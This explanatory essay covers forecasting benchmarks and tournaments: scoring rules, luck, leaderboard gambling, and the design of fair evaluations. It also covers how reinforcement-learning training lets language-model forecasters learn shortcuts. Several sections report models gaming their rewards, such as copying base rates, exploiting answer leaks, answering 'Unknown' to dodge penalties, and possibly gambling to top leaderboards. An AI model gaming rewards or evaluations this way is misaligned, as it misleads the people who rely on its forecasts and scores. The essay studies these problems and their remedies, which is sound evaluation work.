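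Another solution is to compare forecasters only with others who answered the same question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes its peer score, which is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everybody else's, multiplied by 100. If everyone gives a 99.9% chance that the sun will rise, everyone gets zero. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* gives an example in which a forecaster has earned 1,200 points measured against a constant 50% forecast, and the organiser then adds five questions as easy as the sunrise one. Her total rises to 1,700 and its square, which determines her prize, doubles, but her total peer score stays the same.

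Ranking by average peer score would reward a forecaster for answering only questions where she has a large advantage, so Metaculus ranks people by the sum of their scores and gives zero for skipped questions. Metaculus reports that two bots in its spring 2026 bot tournament, which had 297 scored questions, had averages high enough for the top five. One had answered only 51 questions and finished 41st, and the other had answered 137 and finished 21st.

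Ranking forecasters by the sum of their scores again tempts them to copy the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen prove, for a similar score based on the Brier score, that submitting the crowd's average forecast is never worse than skipping a question, even for someone who knows nothing about it. Metaculus therefore hides the crowd's forecast for an initial period on many tournament questions.

### Joining late

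Questions usually get easier as the deadline approaches, so a forecaster can also improve her average by waiting. Suppose a question is open for ten weeks and the event happens. One forecaster says 50% for nine weeks and 95% in the last, for an average Brier score of 0.225. Another joins in the last week, also says 95%, and scores 0.0025. Murmann and Beisemann object that the research identifying superforecasters used Brier scores that don't adjust for this advantage.

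Metaculus averages scores over the whole time a question is open and counts the time before a person's first forecast as zero, so a late joiner gets credit only for the time she took part. Since prizes depend on the square of the total score, somebody who joins a tournament halfway through gets about a quarter of what she would have won by starting on time. Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example with a $1,000 prize pool and two equally good forecasters. The one who starts on time would win about $762 and the one who joins halfway about $190. This makes waiting for the answer unprofitable, though it seems harsh on innocent newcomers.

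A poorly designed coverage rule can penalize honest forecasts, even for someone who cares only about her average score. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, weighted scores by the share of a question's lifetime that a person's forecasts covered, counting only the time until the question resolved. Sempere and Lawsen consider a one-year question about an event that has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks and can't happen later. If it happens, the question closes and the early forecast determines her whole score. If it doesn't, the early forecast counts for only two weeks out of 52, and she can forecast 0% for the rest. She therefore gets the best expected score by forecasting 74% at the start, even though she believes the probability is 10%.

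The remedy, which Metaculus uses, is to keep counting until the planned closing date and give a score of zero for the time after an early resolution. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had raised the problem during IARPA's ACE tournament, but that the other participants voted against changing the rule.

### The best of several hundred

With enough entrants, luck can decide the winner even if everybody answers every question honestly. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated a tournament with 100 questions and 300 entrants. The entrants' typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. In a two-person contest, someone with a typical error of 10 points beat someone with a typical error of 15 points about three times in four. But the tournament winner was most often around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the very best never won.

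The best entrants all forecast close to the true probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. Less accurate entrants missed in different directions, and a few happened to miss mostly toward the actual outcomes, which improved their scores. Suppose every question has a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster's squared errors over 100 questions add up to exactly 25. Someone who randomly says 40% or 60% on each question averages a worse total of 26 but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster, so among dozens of such people, some almost certainly will.

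The result is less extreme when even the best entrants make sizeable errors. Aldous also assumes that people's errors are independent, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to make similar errors. A real winner is therefore probably more skilled than the simulation suggests, but still likely to be less skilled than her score suggests.

The same reasoning applies to Cassi, the AI system that topped ForecastBench's market questions. Dominus set aside 437 entries that were clearly worse than the market price, which left 90. If none of those 90 had a real advantage, about two would still seem significantly better than the market by luck, and two did. If the luck of each was independent and about as large as Cassi's, the best of the 90 would seem to beat the market by about 0.02 in Brier score on average, and Cassi's lead was 0.022. Entries that answer the same questions share some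 of their luck, so chance alone would probably produce a lead smaller than 0.02. Even so, Cassi's score is likely to overstate its skill.

A repeat of the contest gives some idea of how much winners owe to luck. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024), five of the top 15 from 2022 entered again and averaged the 88th percentile, which is good but far from the top of a field of about 3,300. Five volunteers are a small sample, though, and Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, did well twice. He came seventh in 2022 and beat all but four entrants in 2023, although the second time he could see other people's forecasts and market prices before submitting his own.

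### What the remedies cost

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. In the coin example, suppose each period is long and has its own hidden coin. A gambler beats the honest forecaster half the time over one period. To beat him over five periods, she has to guess at least four coins correctly, which happens 19% of the time. Over ten, she needs at least eight, which happens 5% of the time. But if 100 gamblers enter, about five will still finish ahead of the honest forecaster after ten periods.

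The forecasts must also start from different dates. If a system makes all its forecasts in September 2024, testing it separately on each month of 2025 doesn't help, because every month depends on the same election. Metaculus (2026) runs three main bot tournaments a year, so ten tournaments would take more than three years, and developers would have replaced most of the models by then. It also runs two-week contests of about 60 questions, but a single war could affect several contests in a row.

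Organisers can reduce the effect of luck more easily by choosing the best entrants on one set of questions and measuring them on another. In spring 2026, Metaculus selected its team of ten bots on questions that the professionals hadn't answered, then compared the bot and professional teams on 99 others. This prevents a bot's lucky guesses on the first set from inflating its score on the second. It doesn't remove the effect of a bet on an event that influences questions in both sets, because the sets covered the same months.

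Correcting for multiple tests requires stronger evidence when there are more entries. With 527 entries, a single standout needs a p-value below about 0.0001 instead of the usual 0.05, and Cassi's was 0.004. With its amount of data, Cassi would have needed a lead of about 0.033 to pass, so the correction can easily miss a real but modest advantage. Dominus' version was even stricter. It estimated p-values from 2,000 random resamples, so the smallest possible value was 0.0005 and no single entry could have passed. More resamples would fix that but probably wouldn't change the verdict on Cassi.

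Limiting the number of entries per person also helps. A person with two accounts could enter both coin gamblers and win almost every time. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allows each user only one prize-eligible bot, although this doesn't stop friends from coordinating.

Spreading prize money more evenly makes first place less important. When Metaculus changed its prize formula in 2024, Sylvain recalculated the prizes for past tournaments under the new formula. The best forecaster's average share fell from 41% to 21%, while the top ten's combined share rose from 61% to 73%. Making prizes directly proportional to scores would have spread the money further, but Metaculus rejected this because everyone would have received very little.

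Squaring the scores still leaves some reason to gamble. A forecaster who is sure of 600 points has a squared score of 360,000. If she instead bets on one election and has equal chances of finishing with 0 or 1,100 points, her average score drops to 550, but her average squared score rises to 605,000. Metaculus describes its method as essentially proper for a large number of independent questions, and it gives less weight to highly correlated questions, which helps only if the organiser recognises the correlation in advance.

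Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of the prize. In their example with two forecasters, the one who believes an event is 80% likely would expect a 50.5% chance of winning if she reported 80% and a 49.4% chance if she reported 95%, so she does better by being honest. But the better forecaster wins only slightly more often than she would in a coin toss. A second version holds a lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, it nearly always picks the best forecaster, but it guarantees honesty only if learning the answer to one question wouldn't change anyone's forecast on another, which isn't the case when questions depend on the same election.

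### Do AI systems gamble like this?

There is good evidence, including winners' own accounts, that people gamble to top forecasting leaderboards, but little evidence that current AI systems do. In 2025 Paleka and colleagues considered it unclear whether language models made such bets. To bet deliberately on an election, a model must carry the same assumption through dozens of separate questions, and the same researchers had found that models often contradict themselves.

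According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), many of the prize winners in Metaculus' autumn 2025 tournament capped their bots' forecasts, which rules out gambles at 0% or 100%. This is slight evidence against gambling among winners, but a cap wouldn't stop the coin gamblers, whose forecasts are never more extreme than 33% or 67%.

In the spring 2026 results, the professionals beat the bot team on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots could have won by these margins without gambling. On a yes/no question, a very large margin in the logarithmic score means that the losing side gave the actual outcome a low probability, so the bots' biggest wins could come from the professionals' confident mistakes.

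A more direct test would ask a system for the chance of each party winning, the chance of an event under each result, and the chance of the event overall. If it gives each party a 50% chance of winning, and the event an 80% chance if one party wins and 20% if the other does, its overall forecast for the event should be 50%. An overall forecast of 75% on one question may just be an inconsistency. But if its overall forecasts across a hundred questions are all too close to what it expects if the same party wins, the system is in effect betting on the election, whether or not anybody designed it to.

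## How do shortcuts enter training, and how can training remove them?

Training can teach a model shortcuts because the reward usually depends only on the stated probability and the outcome, not on how the model reached that probability.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question about an event with a 50% chance. It answers 30%, 50%, 60% and 90%, and the 90% comes from misreading an article. The reward is minus the squared error. The training algorithm strengthens attempts that beat the average of the four and weakens the others, by these amounts:

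| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.26 | +0.29 | +0.01 |
| 50% | −0.02 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| 60% | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| 90% | +0.22 | −0.43 | −0.11 |

If the event happens, training rewards the misreading most. The honest forecast of 50% scores better only on average, and each question has just one outcome.

Bad reasoning rarely produces the right number in mathematics, but *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* points out that it answers a yes/no question correctly about half the time. A model can therefore earn rewards without learning to reason properly, which *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the "simple reward structure problem."

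A model learns a pattern shared by many questions much more easily than it learns to reason about each one. Suppose 1,000 training questions contain the same phrase and 90% of them resolve "yes". Raising the forecast from 50% to 60% increases the reward by 0.09 after each "yes" and reduces it by 0.11 after each "no". The total gain is about 70, and luck will rarely change it by more than 4. By contrast, a real insight about one central bank might apply to only three questions and make "yes" 60% likely on each. Raising those three forecasts from 50% to 60% gains a total of only 0.03 on average, and there is a 35% chance that most of the three resolve "no" and training pushes the model away from the insight.

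### Learning from coin flips

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) measured how much this noise impairs training, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one copy of a small model for coming close to the right answer. For a second copy, Levy treated the right answer as a percentage chance, flipped a coin with that weighting, and rewarded the model for coming close to 0 or 100, depending on the result. Levy rewarded a third copy only for using the right format.

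After 512 problems, the first copy got about 75% right and the third about 67.5%. The coin-flip version averaged about 65% over several runs, slightly worse than the copy that had learned nothing about the answers. Noise should average out over a longer run, and Levy thinks that learning from outcomes is possible but far slower.

Levy also trained models on resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus, with access to old versions of Wikipedia pages. The models ended up answering 50% to every question. If about 30% of those questions resolved "yes", as on Metaculus historically, always answering 30% would have scored 0.21 instead of 0.25 (lower is better), so the models hadn't learned even the easiest shortcut. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets using a standard setting of the training algorithm that other researchers had found to harm calibration.

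### How training can turn "usually" into "always"

The algorithm is GRPO, which compares attempts at the same question, as in the table above. Its standard form also divides each adjustment by the spread of rewards across those attempts.

Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and a model's attempts all lie close to 90%. Without the division, each outcome pushes the forecast in proportion to the error, which is 10 points for a "yes" and 90 points for a "no". Over ten such events, on average, nine small pushes up balance one large push down, and the forecast stays at 90%. The division makes all ten pushes about the same size, so the forecast climbs towards 100%.

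The same thing can happen to a shortcut. If a model has learned only that 73% of questions resolve "no", the division pushes its forecast for "yes" from 27% towards 0%.

*AlphaBet* extends the analysis to questions with several possible answers. Training then pushes the model toward distorted probabilities, with each outcome's true probability divided by the spread of rewards that outcome would produce. In the paper's experiments, this distortion worsened the Brier score but barely changed how often the answer the model rated most likely was right. A developer who tracks only accuracy could therefore miss the problem.

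*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without it, only 7.9% were, but the model then sometimes switched to Chinese mid-sentence or wrote gibberish.

### Guardrails on the output

Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish, stray foreign-language text and missing explanations. A response without a valid probability got the worst possible Brier score. They also showed the model each question only once, in date order, because repeated questions let it learn the outcomes themselves. (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* found no notable difference between date order and random order, and trained on its questions five times.)

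These rules prevent the model from earning rewards with broken output, but they don't prevent shortcuts. A model could recognize a phrase, choose 80% because of it, and then write a sensible explanation for that number.

Lee and colleagues suggest adding rewards, such as for answering smaller questions that bear on the main one. Another option is to grade the reasoning against a checklist, as the company UniPat AI does. *FutureWorld* objects that such grading ties the reward less directly to accurate forecasting. A checklist could catch a forecast that ignores the evidence, but a model could also learn to write what the grader rewards.

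Turtel and colleagues tested their 14-billion-parameter model on 1,265 later Polymarket questions, all scheduled to close before they built the test. This rule excludes questions that resolved early and still had distant deadlines, a combination that can hint at the answer. They also used another model to look for news that revealed the future. The best version, which combined seven forecasts per question, got a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the model before training, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market.

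A constant forecast would have been a useful comparison. It would have scored about 0.196 if the test questions resolved "yes" as often as Polymarket questions usually do, so much of the improvement from 0.215 to 0.190 could have come from learning the base rate.

The model also made a $52 profit in simulated one-share bets against the market, while o1 made $39. This is better evidence of knowledge beyond the base rate, but leaked news could also produce such a profit. Lightning Rod, the company behind this research, concedes in *Foresight 32B beats frontier LLMs on live Polymarket predictions* that even subtle leakage can distort comparisons with the market. It therefore tested a later model on questions that were still open, and reported that the model beat leading language models.

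That live test rules out leaked answers, but its questions still came from Polymarket. The same model also did no better than Murphy's list of base rates on ForecastBench's templated questions.

### Questions that contained their answers

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, published in December 2025, provides the most direct evidence of how flawed questions affect training. It introduced OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model. Most of the model's training questions ask for a name or a place, so a lucky guess is much less likely than on a yes/no question.

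The researchers started with 248,321 articles from Forbes, CNN, the Hindustan Times, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times. DeepSeek V3 wrote three questions per article, each with background, resolution criteria and an answer taken word for word from the text. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, did most of the checking.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Write three questions per article | 744,963 |
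| Keep those about the future that the article clearly answers | 295,274 |
| Keep the best one from each article | 157,260 |
| Rewrite or delete those that contain the answer | 150,500 |
| Remove numeric answers | 62,279 |
| Keep those that resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

Although DeepSeek was instructed not to reveal the answer, more than 40% of the 157,260 selected questions contained it word for word. Llama's rewriting fixed about 90% of these, and a text search removed the rest. The search can't find paraphrases, so a background paragraph could still give away a winner by describing her without naming her.

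To test the filters, the researchers trained the same model three times with the same settings. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting. Training on 30,000 questions without the leaks made it better, and training on only 10,000 fully filtered questions made it better still.

The researchers say only that the first model was "perhaps" learning shortcuts, which is plausible. Before training, the model got about 19% of the validation questions right. If roughly 40% of the unfiltered questions contained their answers, picking a likely name from the text would have scored higher than trying to forecast. On questions that don't contain their answers, that habit would produce wrong names.

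The unfiltered questions had other faults too. About 60% failed the validity check, usually because the article didn't clearly support the answer. But the second run reportedly removed only the leaks, so it should have kept most of the invalid questions, and the model still improved. The third run is harder to interpret because all of its questions came from Forbes. A direct test would be to insert a wrong name into clean questions and see whether the first model repeats it more often than the others do.

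Some training questions may also have rewarded memory. The model's developers never published its knowledge cutoff, and when asked, the model usually outputs October 2023 or June 2024. If June 2024 is right, its pretraining data may have contained the answers to some questions from early 2024. *AlphaBet* avoids this problem by training only on events that happened after its starting model's release.

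### Why the model answered "Unknown"

The reward can create a shortcut even when the questions are sound. A Brier score alone led the model to answer "Unknown" in about 40% of samples, and adding a reward for correct answers cut that to about 4%. In the version of the score used, a right answer at confidence q earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q², so the model could avoid any penalty by answering "Unknown" at 0% confidence, which always earns zero.

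Suppose the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right. If it reports that probability, it earns 0.19 when right and loses 0.01 when wrong. The average is only 0.01, which gives the model little incentive to learn to guess. Adding one point for every correct answer raises the average to 0.11.

The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still scores best by reporting its actual confidence. Rewarding accuracy alone removes that incentive, because a right answer earns the same at 5% confidence as at 95%. The model trained that way stated such inaccurate confidence levels that it would have scored better by always saying 0%.

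### Testing on other newspapers

A model trained on questions from five news outlets may learn those outlets' habits. The researchers therefore took their test questions from five others: Al Jazeera, Time, The Independent, Fox News and NDTV. They also used a different model, o4-mini-high, to write them. After automatic checks and a manual review, 302 of the original 1,000 questions remained, all resolving between May and August 2025.

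OpenForecaster got a better Brier score on this test than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. This makes it unlikely that the improvement came only from Forbes's choice of stories or DeepSeek's phrasing. But the new questions were made in the same basic way, and all five outlets mostly report things that happened, so a shortcut based on either could still work.

The researchers also tested OpenForecaster on questions from outside their pipeline. On 86 questions from FutureX, a benchmark of upcoming events, it had the highest accuracy of the models they compared. On 449 Metaculus questions, it beat several larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-OSS-120B did significantly better. All of these tests were backtests. Training also improved the model's calibration on general-knowledge and science exams, where patterns in news questions would not help.

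Some of what the model learned depended on the question format. In a separate experiment, training only on open-ended questions brought no improvement on Metaculus' yes/no questions, and training only on yes/no questions barely helped with open-ended ones. Training on both formats improved results on both, so the final version used both. After this training, however, its probabilities for an event and for its opposite were less consistent with each other than before.

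### Removing the easy markets

In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to remove the reward for predicting no change. They collected 1,568 resolved Polymarket events and left out markets whose prices had hardly moved or whose traders were already nearly certain of the correct outcome. An AI agent forecasts each remaining event as of several past dates and can search only news published by each date. The agent isn't shown the market price, so it can't copy it.

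The rule about near-certain markets may create a new pattern. For example, traders might give the favorite 97% in each of 100 markets, and 97 of the favorites might win. If the organizer then removes the markets where traders were nearly certain and right, only the three upsets remain. A model trained on such a set could learn that near-certain favorites lose. The size of the effect depends on the exact cutoff, but a filter that uses the price and not the outcome would avoid it.

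Ye and colleagues trained on events that had closed before March 2026 and tested on events that opened and closed between March and May, so a model could not reuse the answer to a training question. An agent trained on recorded research sessions did better on the later events than the same agent without this training. Both sets of events came from Polymarket, so habits that suit its questions would still have helped.

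*AlphaBet* trained a model with reinforcement learning in the same environment. The model's Brier score (0 is best, 2 is worst) fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on Forecast-Dojo's test events, where giving every option the same probability scores 0.771. It also fell from 0.612 to 0.528 on FutureX, so the improvement carried over to questions other people had chosen.

*AlphaBet* has the model forecast each event on about four different dates. This gives the model practice with incomplete evidence, but it doesn't remove clues in the wording. The question is the same each time, so the model can be rewarded for using the same telltale phrase on every date. Better evidence against shortcuts comes from an experiment in which one version of the model forecast from evidence that another had gathered. It showed that training had improved both the search and the use of what it found, and the better search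 would be hard to explain if the model had only learned to recognize phrases.

### Training on questions the system writes itself

*Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads 125 websites every day and writes questions about events due to resolve the next day. Nobody knows the answers when the system makes its first forecasts, but many of them are online by the time training begins.

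The system therefore splits the work between two groups of AI agents. One searches for evidence while a question is open and saves what it finds. The other learns to forecast from these saved files, so it can't look up the outcome later or learn to steer the search towards pages that reveal the answer. This training raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 1.3 percentage points for each of two models and also improved numerical forecasts.

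Chen and colleagues argue that such steady gains are a sign that no answers leaked, because a leak would have ruined the reward. That seems too confident, since a leak in a few percent of the files could also produce a small, steady gain.

They also have the system study its failures and write harder questions of the same kind. For a weightlifting final, the system replaced a question about who would win with one about the winner's total in kilograms. The same agent's accuracy fell from 60% to 53% on the harder questions, but its confidence still separated right answers from wrong about as well as before. Training on the harder questions lowered the Brier score by a further 1.6%.

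This can stop an agent from collecting rewards on questions that are nearly decided. But a system that looks for failures won't find a shortcut that produces correct answers. If the question writer's phrasing gives away the answers, the agent will do well on those questions and the system will look for weaknesses elsewhere. The one-day horizon also favors predicting no change.

FutureX is an outside check, because another team writes its questions and nobody knows the answers in advance. Chen and colleagues' system ranked first there for three weeks in a row. The ranking applies to the whole system, including its search agents and a library of written advice, so it doesn't show how much the training contributed.

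### Forecasts that have to fit together

A forecaster who says 27% to everything gives both an event and its opposite 27%, although the two probabilities must add up to 100%. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) penalize such contradictions during training. For each question, a language model writes related questions, such as ones about the opposite outcome, a full set of alternatives, or stricter and looser versions of the same event. GPT-5.1 forecasts them all, and a smaller model learns to revise those forecasts. It loses points for inaccuracy, for contradictions and for moving too far from the original forecasts.

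The penalty discourages answering "no" to everything or favoring whatever outcome the question names. But, like the earlier idea of asking each question both ways and adding up the answers, it can't detect a forecaster who always predicts no change, and it can miss one who copies market prices.

On later ForecastBench questions, the revised forecasts had a Brier score of 0.138, 9.3% better than the originals' 0.152. The training questions also came from ForecastBench, which reuses its templates, so the smaller model could have learned how often questions from each template resolve "yes". One experiment suggests that this wasn't the main reason for the improvement. When Yuan and colleagues removed GPT-5.1's written reasoning but kept the questions and probabilities, the improvement shrank to 2.7%. Simply adjusting the original forecasts until they no longer contradicted one another improved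 the score by 2.8%.

### Training towards the crowd's forecast

After training on resolved questions failed, Levy tried market prices as the training target. A price is a much steadier signal than an outcome. If an event has a 27% chance, the price will usually be near 27%, whereas the outcome is always 0% or 100%. But the model may also learn the traders' mistakes, such as overpaying for "yes".

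Levy trained small models on the 512 Polymarket markets with the most trading, giving them a news summary for each but not the price. The smallest model's average penalty for differing from the market fell from 1.66 to 0.42, compared with 0.62 for the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These numbers measure how well a model reproduces the market's forecasts, not how often those forecasts come true.

The trained models also relied heavily on the summaries. One question was whether Israel and Iran would break their ceasefire by 11 July 2025. The summary wrongly indicated that they had, and a trained model gave a probability of 100%, while the market's was 0.6%. Relying on the summary had presumably improved scores on most of the training questions.

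Metaculus had a similar problem with prompts, the written instructions that a bot gets with each question. Wilson built a program that tried many prompts and kept those whose forecasts would score best if Metaculus' crowd forecast were the true probability. On 230 new questions, where answering 50% to everything would score zero, GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 with an ordinary prompt and 21.5 with the best one. The same prompt lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 20.3 to 16.3.

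The tuned prompt then scored lower than the ordinary one on live questions with real outcomes. It averaged 2.76 points per question in the autumn 2025 tournament, while the ordinary prompt averaged 4.71, according to a follow-up that Metaculus published in May 2026. Each answered about 350 questions, so luck may explain part of the gap. Other possible reasons are that some crowd forecasts were out of date when Wilson used them, or that the tuning questions differed from those in the tournament.

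The ordinary prompt also included a sentence saying that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, while the tuned prompt focused on arguing both sides. If the tournament had many questions on which nothing changed, that sentence may have helped more than the tuning did.

### Balancing "yes" and "no"

The simplest way to stop a model from learning to answer "no" is to remove "no" questions from the training set until half of the answers are "yes". Paleka and colleagues balanced their data this way for the classifier that measured clues in questions, which made sense because they didn't need usable probabilities. But a forecasting model does need them, and balancing changes what the right probabilities are.

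Take the earlier example of a skilled forecaster and 100 questions, of which 27 resolved "yes". Suppose a developer removes "no" questions at random until 27 remain, and a model learns to sort questions into the same two groups as she does:

| Group | Share "yes" in reality | Share "yes" after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| More likely events | 55% | 77% |
| Less likely events | 8.3% | 20% |

If the model then forecasts 77% and 20% on real questions, its Brier score is 0.172, about halfway between her 0.145 and the 0.197 from always forecasting 27%. The model still ranks the events correctly, so its accuracy on a balanced test wouldn't reveal the problem.

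The developer can correct this afterwards by multiplying the odds of each forecast by 27/73. For example, a forecast of 77% has odds of about 3.3 to 1, which become about 1.2 to 1, or 55%. To make this correction, the developer needs to know the base rate of the questions the model will be asked, and that rate can change quickly, as it did on Metaculus in spring 2020.

Negating a random half of the questions, as in the test for shortcuts described earlier, balances the answers without distorting the probabilities. But if the negated questions all contain "not" or "fail to", the model can learn to say "yes" whenever those words appear, so the rewording has to sound natural, for example, by asking whether a minister will still be in office instead of whether she will not resign.

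A balanced question set can still contain lopsided groups, such as ForecastBench's vaccine and swimming questions. Balancing each group separately would remove that pattern too, but the model would no longer learn that new vaccines are rare and swimming records usually stand, which a good forecaster needs to know.

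## How can a benchmark make shortcuts earn nothing?

Organisers can rarely see how a forecaster reached a number, but they can choose the questions and the scoring so that a known shortcut scores no better than a forecast anybody could have submitted. Each method stops only some shortcuts. For example, scoring against a constant forecast removes the reward for leaning towards "no", but not the reward for copying market prices.

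### Choosing the forecast that earns zero

A skill score gives zero to a reference forecast, so the choice of reference decides which shortcuts look like skill. In an earlier example, a forecaster predicted whether leaders would leave office, knowing only how long each question had to run. Her Brier score was 0.135. Here she is next to a colleague who also follows the countries and scores 0.120:

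| Reference forecast | Its Brier score | Skill, deadlines only | Skill, colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 46% | 52% |
| Overall base rate | 0.196 | 31% | 39% |
| Base rate for each deadline | 0.135 | 0% | 11% |

The colleague leads in every row. Measuring everyone against the same reference can't change the ranking of people who answered the same questions, but it does change what their scores mean. Only the last row shows that the first forecaster contributed nothing beyond the calendar.

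The best reference is therefore the most accurate forecast that takes no judgment to make. For a question with a public price, that is usually the market price. For a templated question, it may be the share of similar questions that resolved "yes", and for a bond yield, the latest value. In Murphy's test on ForecastBench's templated questions, Cassi's skill was 35% when measured against a forecast of 50% on every question, but only 6% against Murphy's list of base rates.

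The organiser should fix the reference before anyone knows the outcomes, but a reference based on the past can turn out to be too easy to beat. For example, Metaculus' historical base rate of 30% was so far off in spring and summer 2020 that a forecaster who answered 50% to every question would have earned a skill score of 18% against it.

A benchmark can name several reference forecasts and require a forecaster to beat them all. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) did this for predictions of which brands a chatbot would mention. In each of four rounds, the main predictor had to beat a constant, the overall rate and each brand's own history on both the Brier and the logarithmic score. It passed every round. But in two rounds the predictor was only a pooled rate from nine or twelve answers, so it may have passed just by using a better record of the past.

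Organisers should also average the scores across questions before dividing by the reference's average. If the market probability is 1% and the event doesn't happen, the market's squared error is 0.0001. A forecaster who said 3% has an error of 0.0009, so her skill on that question is −800%. A few such questions could outweigh hundreds of others, and forecasters would have a reason to distort their probabilities. Subtracting the reference's error instead of dividing by it also avoids this.

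### Scores on which all constants tie

Weather forecasters found a way to score forecasts so that giving the same answer every time earns nothing. In *Equitable Skill Scores for Categorical Forecasts* (1992), Lev Gandin and Allan Murphy called a score equitable if all constant forecasts and all random guesses earn the same on average.

When forecasters answer only "yes" or "no", a benchmark can make always giving the same answer earn nothing just by changing the points. If b is the base rate of "yes", a correct "yes" earns (1 − b)/b points, a correct "no" earns b/(1 − b), and a wrong answer loses one. When 27 of 100 questions resolve "yes", a correct "yes" earns 2.70 points and a correct "no" earns 0.37. Someone who always says "no" then gains 27 points and loses 27, while someone who always says "yes" gains 73 and loses 73, so both score zero. A perfect forecaster averages one point per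 question.

Under this scheme, each of Sergeant Finley's correct tornado warnings would have earned about 54 points and each correct "no tornado" about 0.019. His average would have been 0.523, the same as his score on Peirce's measure in 1884.

A strictly proper score can't be equitable. If a forecaster knows only that 27% of questions resolve "yes", a proper score must give her the best expected result for saying 27%, but an equitable score can't favor one constant forecast over another. An equitable score therefore lacks this incentive to report honest probabilities. With the points above, she should answer "yes" whenever she thinks the chance is over 27%, and that answer earns the same whether she believed 30% or 95%. An equitable score can therefore supplement the Brier score but not replace it.

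Equitable scores also fail to remove shortcuts that depend on the type of question. A person who says "no" to all of ForecastBench's vaccine questions and "yes" to all of its swimming questions would get nearly full marks on a mixture of the two. Scoring each type separately would stop that, but if every vaccine question resolves "no", the formula divides by zero and that group has no score.

### Adjusting for difficult questions

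A common reference works when everyone answers the same questions. If forecasters answer different ones, their averages may reflect differences in the questions more than differences in skill. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) tested seven models and attributed 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. *An IRT forecasting model* makes the same point about human forecasters, whose average scores depend on which events they choose. It borrows a method from educational testing that estimates ability and item difficulty together.

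ForecastBench has a simpler adjustment, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) writes as:

adjusted score = Brier score − γ + average γ

Here γ is the estimated difficulty of the question, and adding the average back returns the result to a familiar scale. For market questions, γ is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Two forecasters who each answer one question show the effect:

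| | Ana | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 5% | 50% |
| Outcome | no | yes |
| Difficulty, γ | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Forecast | 10% | 60% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.010 | 0.160 |
| Adjusted score (lower is better) | 0.134 | 0.036 |

Ana has the better Brier score because her question was easy, but she did slightly worse than the market, while Bea beat the market. The adjustment doesn't remove luck. If Bea's event hadn't happened, her adjusted score would have been 0.236.

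ForecastBench's templated questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates each question's difficulty, γ, from the forecasters' results with a two-way fixed-effects model. The model treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's usual level, the question's difficulty and an unexplained remainder, and finds the levels and difficulties that minimize the sum of the squared remainders.

For example, a language model might score 0.10 on question A and 0.30 on question B. A human answers only A and scores 0.08, while a newer bot answers only B and scores 0.25. Because the language model did 0.20 worse on B, the method treats B as 0.20 harder. The human beat the language model by 0.02 and the bot beat it by 0.05, so the bot ranks above the human even though they answered different questions.

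The adjustment removes the advantage of answering only easy questions, which coverage rules also limit. On market questions, anyone who copies the price from the due date gets zero before the average is added back. The adjustment's effect on patterns in the templates depends on how many entrants have found them. Almost every system answers "no" to the vaccine questions, so their estimated difficulty is close to zero and answering "no" adds little to the score. But if most entrants have missed a pattern in another template, an entrant who finds it gets full credit until the others find it too.

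### How far to trust the adjustment

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. According to Dominus, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true order, compared with 0.81 for Metaculus' peer score, 0.78 for a version of the skill score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. The simulations included cases where the market and the forecasters differed over which questions were hard.

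The real comparison between humans and AI is harder. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the benchmark had to infer their relative accuracy entirely through other models. Bad luck for one of those models can change the ranking. In the small example above, if the language model had been unlucky on question A and scored 0.15, the human would have beaten it by 0.07 and ranked above the bot.

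Those intermediate models also get worse as their knowledge ages. The fixed-effects model assumes that a forecaster's skill stays constant, so an old model's growing errors would make questions look harder than they are and newer entrants look better than they are. ForecastBench therefore stops using a model to estimate difficulty once its training cutoff is more than a year old.

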